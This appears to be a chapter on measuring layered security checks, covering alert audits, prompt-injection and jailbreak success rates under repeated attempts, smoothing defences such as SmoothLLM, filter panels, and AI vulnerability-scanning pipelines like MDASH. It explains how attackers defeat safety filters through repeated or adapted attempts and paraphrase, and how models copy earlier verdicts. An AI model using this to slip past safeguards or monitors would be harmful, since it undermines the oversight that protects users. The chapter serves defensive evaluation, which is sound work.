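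Random audits cover cases that no reviewer would otherwise see. A person re-examines a random sample of the alerts that the model has closed and counts the attacks in it. This exposes gross failures quickly. In Canale's first experiment, roughly a third of the alerts that Gemini 4 closed showed signs of an attack, so a random sample of ten would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one such alert.

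Audits can take months to find a missed attack when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, and a model closed half of the attacks and 90% of the harmless alerts, about one in every 1,800 closed alerts would be an attack. Someone who audited ten closed alerts a day would take about 180 days on average to find the first one, and the model would keep missing half of the attacks in the meantime. Twenty seeded attacks would reveal the same failure within a day if they resembled the real ones.

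Auditors can also show automation bias. If they see the "benign" verdict and its explanation, they may overlook about as many attacks as Bono's second group did, and the audit would report roughly half of the true number. Mixing closed alerts into the ordinary queue without their verdicts avoids this. Adding three closed alerts a day would take an eighth of the capacity of a reviewer who handles 24 alerts a day.

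## Inputs written by an attacker

An audit of closed alerts estimates how often a system errs on alerts like those in the sample. The estimate no longer applies when an attacker writes the input to make the system fail. Suppose a filter misses one harmful message in 10,000 in ordinary traffic. An attacker who finds the kind of message it misses can send only that kind, and the filter may then miss close to 100% of that attacker's messages.

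If a filter sometimes misses a message by chance, an attacker can resend the message until it gets through. A systematic error takes more work to find, but it then works every time, against everyone who uses the same filter. Correlated errors make the search easier, because an input that fools one model on a panel may fool the others too. Attackers can also manipulate confidence scores. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) shows that small changes of wording that keep the meaning can shift a model's stated confidence.

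### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.02 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A 2% success rate is realistic for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment against an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its inputs to the target. Single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards on.

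The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened before. If 2% of an attacker's goals are always achievable and the rest never are, 50 attempts at each goal still achieve only 2% of them. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Success rates in two published tests rose more slowly than it predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat:

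| Model and setting | One attempt | Several attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

Safeguards lowered the last result to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed even without safeguards, so a rate measured in one setting is weak evidence about the rate in another.

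Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios.

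Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a probability that varies between harmful requests, following a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Attempts at the same request are still independent. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is roughly

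1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, single attempts succeed 2% of the time on average, as before, but 50 attempts succeed on 22% of requests and 1,000 attempts on 42%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one kind of attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore point a team to the wrong threat.

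Voting over repeated runs helps only against random misses. If each run of a filter has an independent 2% chance of missing a harmful message, taking the majority vote of three runs lowers that chance to 0.12%. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has about a 6% chance of getting at least one message through, instead of 64%.

A long record of failed attacks is also limited evidence that future attacks will fail. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach will fail too. The 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, with 95% confidence, only if they were a random sample of all future attempts.

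### Randomised smoothing and its certificates

Randomised smoothing uses a vote to make an attacker's small changes to an input less effective. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority verdict. If an attack depends on a few carefully chosen characters, the random alterations may disrupt them in most copies.

For some kinds of alteration, the vote also yields a certificate, a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter the verdict. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) derives one for a detector that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and decides whether it is malicious. For each vote, the method copies the file, deleting each byte independently with probability d. Let μ be the probability that the detector calls such a copy malicious.

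Now suppose an attacker edits r bytes. An edit can affect a copy only if the random deletion leaves some trace of it, and with probability at least dʳ it leaves none. The edits can therefore lower μ by at most 1 − dʳ. The file keeps its malicious verdict as long as μ − (1 − dʳ) is at least 1/2, which gives

r ≤ ln(1.5 − μ) / ln d.

With d = 0.995 and μ = 0.99, the limit is 134 bytes. The proof covers every way of inserting, deleting or replacing up to that many bytes, and it holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the detector works.

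Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a real file, so the software estimates a lower bound from roughly a thousand or more copies, and abstains if the bound is below one half. The certificate then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. Deleting more bytes extends it but eventually costs accuracy, as the results on one malware dataset show:

| Bytes deleted from each copy | Accuracy | Median certified change |
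|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The detector can work with so little of a file because the researchers trained it on files with bytes deleted. Even so, 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the set.

A certificate guarantees that a verdict is stable, but a stable verdict can still be wrong. It also counts edits, which are a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues note that "likes" and "hates" are one word apart, so an opinion classifier certified against any one-word change must be wrong about one of two sentences that differ only in that word. Such a certificate could even be harmful in vulnerability detection. If adding one validation call fixes a flaw, a detector certified against that edit must give the flawed and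 fixed code the same verdict.

The greater problem for a text filter is paraphrase, which can change nearly every word of a harmful request, far more than any certificate of this kind allows, and leave the request just as harmful. Later work has extended the certificates without removing this limit. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete more from long texts than from short ones, which increased the average certified change by more than 50% across four tasks, including spam detection. They still call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls its method Certified Semantic Smoothing, but its certificate also covers only a limited number of token replacements.

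### SmoothLLM and later tests of it

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses smoothing to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. It alters some characters in each copy of a prompt, has the model answer every copy, and follows the majority on whether to refuse. In the original tests, it reduced the success rate of one kind of attack, which adds a machine-generated string to the request, to below 1%.

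Its guarantee needs the extra assumption that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, two old models with 7 billion parameters each. The attacks' success rates fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but not to zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve levels off at 1.3%.

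One proposal is to assume only that such attacks succeed with probability at most ε after k changes, and to estimate ε from known attacks. This makes the guarantee more realistic, but a new attack may have a higher ε. The formula also treats the copies of a prompt as independent votes with the same chance of success. If the remaining 1.3% comes from a few prompts that still work after every alteration, extra copies will not stop them.

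Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, compared stored attacks, written against an undefended model, with attacks adapted to SmoothLLM. They also measured how often the models followed harmless instructions correctly:

| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defence | SmoothLLM, stored attacks | SmoothLLM, adapted attacks | Harmless instructions followed, without and with SmoothLLM |
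|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98% | 52% | 60% | 38%, 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 6% | 8% | 37%, 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 24% | 28% | 62%, 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 34% | 40% | 63%, 44% |

Adapting the attacks raised their success rate by a modest two to eight percentage points, but the researchers tried only one method of adaptation. The loss of usefulness is harder to accept, because the three open models followed only about half as many harmless instructions as before.

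Lin and colleagues' own method repairs the altered copies before the model reads them, which preserved most of the model's usefulness. With ten copies and a target of 95%, the guarantee in their title holds only if the model refuses each altered copy with a probability of at least 89%, which the theorem does not ensure. In the adaptive test on Vicuna, 22% of attacks still succeeded.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), the largest recent test, used attacks that fall outside the assumption. Its 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, read as ordinary language, and their harm lies in their meaning. They contain no short string whose removal would stop the attack, so the certificate doesn't apply. Across six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time without a defence and 15.17% with SmoothLLM, a difference small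 enough to be chance. With four other defences against single prompts, average success rates were between 10.66% and 16.00%.

The choice of model mattered far more. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Nobody had adapted the prompts to the defences, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

### Panels of filters

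A panel of filters can recognise harmful meaning that a count of edits ignores, but it has no certificate, so its value rests on measured rates. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, had three small models read a prompt together with the answer to it, and flagged the answer if at least two called it harmful. This makes HeteroGuard an output filter. The researchers tried all 20 panels of three from a pool of six models, on answers that five other models gave to 5,000 prompts. They compared the panels with three runs of Llama 3.1 8B and with Llama Guard 3, a model built for filtering. Each cell gives the share of harmful answers caught, then the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged:

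| Model that wrote the answers | Mixed panel (median) | Three runs of one model | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6%, 3.5% | 49.6%, 5.4% | 31.6%, 6.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4%, 4.7% | 51.4%, 6.4% | 26.7%, 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6%, 2.9% | 30.6%, 3.2% | 23.2%, 7.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5%, 10.8% | 37.9%, 4.8% | 36.0%, 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2%, 12.9% | 36.6%, 4.8% | 13.2%, 0.6% |

The mixed panel's flags were right more often than the repeated model's on the two GLM targets, and less often on the other three. Mixing models mostly traded misses against false alarms. Even in its best result, the typical mixed panel missed almost a third of the harmful answers. Chen and colleagues recommend using it to decide what to review first, not as a complete safeguard. A much larger model supplied the reference labels. The prompts came from existing collections, so the test did not include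 an attacker trying to beat the panel.

Papers that tested input-checking panels on other collections report higher detection rates. *GuardNet* (2026) combines several small neural networks and reports an F1 score of 0.92 with a false-alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 harmless messages a day would block 10,000 of them. The paper also found that the result depends strongly on the data used to set the threshold. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which checks both the prompt and the response, detected 93.9% of attacks on the old model ChatGLM3-6B, while the best competing defence detected 72.0%. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

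A single filter with a well-chosen threshold can match these figures. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested filters on 150 prompt injections and 150 harmless requests. At the default threshold, Gemma4-8B caught 67% of the attacks when it answered with a single token and 83% when it reasoned first. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, three specialised models caught 96% to 99%. However, a 1% rate means only one or two false alarms in 150 harmless requests, so very few cases determine each threshold. In one configuration, the software counted incomplete answers as harmless, which reduced detection to 55%.

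Suppose two filters each miss 10% of an attacker's messages, and either can block a message. If their misses are independent, 1% of messages get through, and the attacker needs an average of 100 attempts for one success, compared with 10 against a single filter. If half of the messages that one filter misses also get past the other, 5% get through and the average is 20. Suspending an account after a few blocked messages also limits the number of attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account.

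## Several checks in sequence

Most security pipelines chain several of these measures. Typically, a model scans the code, software removes duplicate reports, another model reviews the rest, and a person confirms the findings. The number of real flaws that reach the end depends on each stage's error rate and on whether the stages make the same mistakes.

### When every filter must agree

If four filters applied in sequence each keep 90% of real findings and their errors are independent, about 66% of real findings (0.9⁴) pass all four. To keep 90% overall under the same assumption, each filter would have to keep about 97.4%.

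Take 1,000 findings, of which 50 are real, and let each filter also let through 30% of the false ones:

| After | Real findings | False findings | Precision | False findings removed per real one lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 950 | 5% | |
| One | 45 | 285 | 14% | 133 |
| Two | 40.5 | 85.5 | 32% | 44 |
| Three | 36.5 | 25.7 | 59% | 15 |
| Four | 32.8 | 7.7 | 81% | 5 |

The fourth filter raises precision from 59% to 81%, but it spares the analyst only about 22 reviews and discards between three and four real flaws. A team with time to read 62 findings would do better without it.

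The table assumes independent errors, which filters built on similar models are unlikely to make. Suppose that 20% of the false findings are convincing enough to pass every filter, and that 5% of the real ones look harmless enough to fail every filter. The other rates can be set so that each filter, tested alone, still keeps 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones. After four filters:

| Errors | Real findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
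|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 32.8 | 7.7 | 81% |
| Partly shared | 38.3 | 190 | 17% |
| Identical | 45 | 285 | 14% |

When filters share errors, a few more real findings survive, because the filters tend to reject the same ones. But precision falls sharply, because the 190 convincing false findings get through however many similar filters the team adds. A team that tested each filter separately and multiplied the results would expect about eight false findings in its final list.

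The correct calculation multiplies the share of cases that passes the first filter by the share of those that passes the second, and so on. A team therefore has to measure each stage on the cases that reach it.

### When any detector can raise a case

Detectors that can each raise a case alone have the opposite effect. Suppose a program has 10,000 places to check, 20 of them vulnerable, and each detector finds half of the real flaws and flags 2% of the harmless places. One detector reports 10 real flaws and about 200 false alarms. Four independent detectors together find 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% of the flaws, or 18.75 on average, and flag 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% of the harmless places, or about 775. Precision falls from 4.8% to 2.4%.

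Shared misses limit the gain from combining detectors. If no detector can find four of the 20 flaws, recall cannot exceed 80%, and four detectors that each find half of all 20 flaws reach 78%. Shared false positives do less harm, because when four detectors flag the same harmless place, they add only one item to the list.

Many pipelines combine the two arrangements, with broad detection first and strict filtering afterwards. If the four detectors feed the four filters from the first example and all errors are independent, the final list has 12.3 real flaws and 6.3 false ones. That is more real flaws and fewer false ones than a single detector produces, but the filters discard more than six real flaws that the detectors found.

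### Why the order matters

If neither of two filters uses the other's verdict, the same findings survive in either order, and only the cost changes. In the first example, a filter lets through 330 of the 1,000 findings. If the filter costs $0.10 per finding and a human review costs $50, running the filter first costs $16,600 in total, compared with about $50,000 for running it after the human review.

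The cheapest check should not always go first, though. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of two checks per case, and a₁ and a₂ the shares of cases they pass on. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + a₁c₂ per case, which is the cheaper order when

c₁ / (1 − a₁) < c₂ / (1 − a₂).

The check with the lower cost per case removed should run first. A $1 check that removes 5% of cases costs $20 per removal, so it should run after a $10 check that removes 80%, which costs $12.50 per removal.

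This formula doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes. If an early stage drops a real flaw, as happened with most of Pillow's later-disclosed vulnerabilities, no later stage can recover it. The early stages are also usually the cheap ones that process the least input. A doubtful case can instead be moved to the bottom of the queue, or it can skip the weak stage, as the riskiest alerts did in Canale's complete pipeline.

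The order of the checks also determines which earlier verdicts each reviewer or model can see. Only accepted findings move on, so a later stage that copies the previous verdict always lets the finding through. Suppose that each of the last three filters in the first example copies half of the time and otherwise judges as before. Each then passes 95% of the real findings it receives and 65% of the false ones. The final list has 38.6 real findings and 78 false ones, so precision falls from 81% to 33%. The 50% copying rate is invented, but Liu and Gao's false assurances and Bono's phishing trial both show models and people moving towards a verdict they have seen.

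### The MDASH pilot

In November 2026 GitHub and Microsoft published results from a pilot of MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding vulnerabilities. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents running on several models, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). The pilot scanned six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. It reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026).

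The Taiwanese press report 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) describes the stages between those two totals:

| Stage | Who did it | What it removed or produced |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Microsoft's MAI Cyber model | Thousands of raw findings |
| Deduplication | GitHub Security Lab | Removed repeated reports |
| Manual validation | Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab | Removed findings they could not confirm, and added a proposed fix to the rest |
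| Private report | Sent to the maintainers | 99 reports |
| Repair, by 15 November | Maintainers | 55 fixed, 14 of them in a released version |

The totals don't show how many of the removed findings were duplicates and how many were false, but earlier steps probably removed most of them before the researchers checked the rest. The researchers spent an average of about two days checking each project, which comes to 12 working days for one person, or 84 person-days if all seven worked on every project. If 2,000 findings had reached them, the fewest that "thousands" can mean, they would have had between 3 and 20 minutes for each. No person carefully reviewed any real flaws that the earlier steps removed.

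Readers also cannot tell from the totals how many real flaws the pilot discarded. Out of 2,000 findings, about 1,900 did not become reports. Dropping a true duplicate loses nothing, but if 1% of the 1,900 were separate real flaws, the pilot lost 19, compared with the 55 that maintainers have fixed. Even if a random audit of 300 discards found no real flaws, the pilot could still have lost nearly 19.

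The maintainers' response is good evidence about precision. They fixed 56% of the reports by mid-November, and some of the rest may still be waiting. A fix doesn't prove that the problem was a vulnerability, as curl's long list of ordinary bugs shows. All six projects receive money from a GitHub fund for open-source security, so they may respond faster than most projects.

An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start, and that the validated reports made this much quicker. At the old rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken the maintainers 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The pilot moved most of that work to Microsoft and GitHub, but could not move all of it. A Netty maintainer said the hard part is now fixing the flaws, which depends on the maintainers' limited time.

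Trail of Bits tries to reduce that part too by sending patches. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues, 19 of which maintainers had closed with a fix. Many of its reports went through private channels and are not counted.

MDASH has had similar results on Linux. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) records 38 merged fixes and 33 CVEs from the 59 reports. The researchers also built eight working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A working exploit of this kind is stronger evidence that a bug is dangerous than a merged fix is.

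### How GitHub Security Lab audits code

GitHub Security Lab, which removed the duplicates in the pilot, also runs its own audits. Its open-source software splits an audit into small tasks for a model. A third-party summary, daily.dev's *How to scan for vulnerabilities with GitHub Security Lab's open source AI-powered*, lists the stages as threat modelling, suggesting possible flaws, and a strict audit that requires concrete evidence for each suggestion.

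Peter Stöckli, a researcher at the lab, explains the threat model in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, an interview by Zorz (2026). It lists the program's components, the points where input enters and the actions users can take. For most of these, it also records what the program is meant to do. For example, a library's whole purpose may be to run commands. A function that runs them is an exploitable flaw only if this is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach the function. Many false positives come from missing this kind of context, which the threat model provides before the search for flaws starts.

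If the list omits an entry point, or wrongly records a dangerous feature as intended, the mistake affects every later task that relies on the list. Stöckli says that his team seldom discards a threat model but sometimes adds information from elsewhere, which should help with omissions.

GitHub says the main difficulty in giving a model more freedom to search is that it invents findings and produces more false positives. Separating suggestion from audit is a sensible answer, since the first step can suggest many possible flaws if the audit is strict. The method has found more than 80 vulnerabilities in over 40 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev. One was in the chat program Rocket.Chat, whose login code started a password check but did not wait for the result. In JavaScript, the placeholder for an unfinished result counts as "true", so such code can accept a wrong password. The summary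 also gives a "high-severity true positive rate" of about 21%. This is the share of findings that were both real and serious, so it should not be read as overall precision.

The lab uses a different sequence for warnings from CodeQL. daily.dev's *AI-supported vulnerability triage with the GitHub Security Lab Taskflow Agent* describes tasks that gather information, look for reasons to dismiss the warning, write a report and validate it, before a person reviews the result. The process had found about 30 real vulnerabilities when the summary appeared. All warnings of the same type go through the same template, which works well because, as GitHub observes, false positives from some of CodeQL's checks tend to have similar causes. But a badly worded reason for dismissal would lead the system to dismiss warnings about real flaws in every project.

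A researcher at the lab validates every finding before reporting it, and each report includes a proof of concept. Stöckli says the lab aims to handle false positives itself, and he credits the checks, along with help in fixing and testing, for a 95% fix rate. That rate covers only the reports the lab chose to send.

### Anthropic's two routes to disclosure

Some findings in Anthropic's disclosure process skip an independent check and go directly to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers ask for untriaged findings. Anthropic's public dashboard separates these from findings that have passed the check. It also shows how many reports maintainers have acknowledged, how many flaws they have patched in a release, and how many flaws have a CVE or a GitHub security advisory. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

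Comparing the two routes could give a rough estimate of the check's effect on precision. If maintainers confirmed 80% of the checked findings and 40% of the direct ones, the estimated effect would be 40 percentage points. The estimate would be rough because maintainers who ask for untriaged findings may run different kinds of project. Reviewers could also apply the check to the direct findings without acting on the result, then compare their rejections with the maintainers' decisions to see which valid findings the check would have rejected.

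### Testing a whole pipeline

Testing each stage alone misses the errors that stages share, so a team also has to test the pipeline from end to end. The most informative method is to plant known flaws in the code before the first stage and record where each one disappears. Here is an invented result for 40 planted flaws:

| Stage | Planted flaws left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| In the code | 40 | |
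| File selection sends the code to the model | 34 | 85% |
| The model reports the flaw | 27 | 79% |
| A reviewing model accepts it | 24 | 89% |
| A proof of concept works | 18 | 75% |

Recall is 18 out of 40, or 45%, although no stage loses more than a quarter of what it receives. With only 40 flaws, the true figure could be about 30% to 60%. A perfect reviewing model would raise the number of flaws found only to about 20. Sending all the code to the scanning model would raise it to about 21, if the extra flaws were caught at the same rate as those the model already receives, and that change may need only a new line in a settings file.

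Planted test cases have to enter at the first stage. The CyberGym benchmark gives a system a description of a known vulnerability and the unpatched code, then tests whether it can build a working attack, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's multi-agent AI system tops Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*. MDASH scored 88.45% on it in May 2026. CyberGym is a good test of the proof-of-concept stage, but it doesn't measure whether a scanner would have noticed the flaw without the description.

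A team can find out what a stage contributes by removing it and rerunning the pipeline on the same cases. Removing AIDA's reviewer more than halved its token use without significantly changing its results. GitHub Security Lab applies the same idea to prompts. Stöckli says his team tests prompts against each other and deletes any added instruction that brings no benefit, because too many instructions can now limit a model. These tests require less computation when the software stores each stage's output, as GitHub's does, because only the stages after the removed one have to run again.

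Testing the removal of one stage at a time can give misleading results when two stages catch the same errors. If two filters each reject the same 100 false findings, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both lets all 100 through. A team should test removing both together before it deletes anything. It should also keep the reviewers' hours fixed during the test, because removing a filter lengthens their queue and they may miss more.

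The test cases must also differ from those used to tune the pipeline. In Canale's design, the model caused no missed attacks in the simulations used for development, but it caused four in new ones. For code, this means keeping whole projects and types of flaw out of tuning, because two flaws from one project may share functions and coding habits.

A model tested on old vulnerabilities may also have seen the published fixes during training. Threatcop's *Microsoft MDASH AI vulnerability scanner* reports that MDASH found 96% of five years of confirmed flaws in one Windows component and 100% in another. These tests used the code from before the fixes, but a model could still have learned about the fixes in training. Microsoft took more care with a later model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash. According to the directory site TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), Microsoft excluded 92 of a benchmark's 905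 tasks because they overlapped with the training data, and the model solved 92.3% of the rest. Counting all 92 as solved would have raised its score only to 93.1%. For a model that solves 40% of unfamiliar tasks, the same overlap could raise the score by six points.

Testing on code that nobody outside the company has seen avoids the problem. Microsoft also tested MDASH on StorageDrive, an unreleased driver that it uses internally, according to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*. Threatcop reports an internal test in which MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities with no false positives. A scanner that misses up to 13% of similar flaws could still find all 21.
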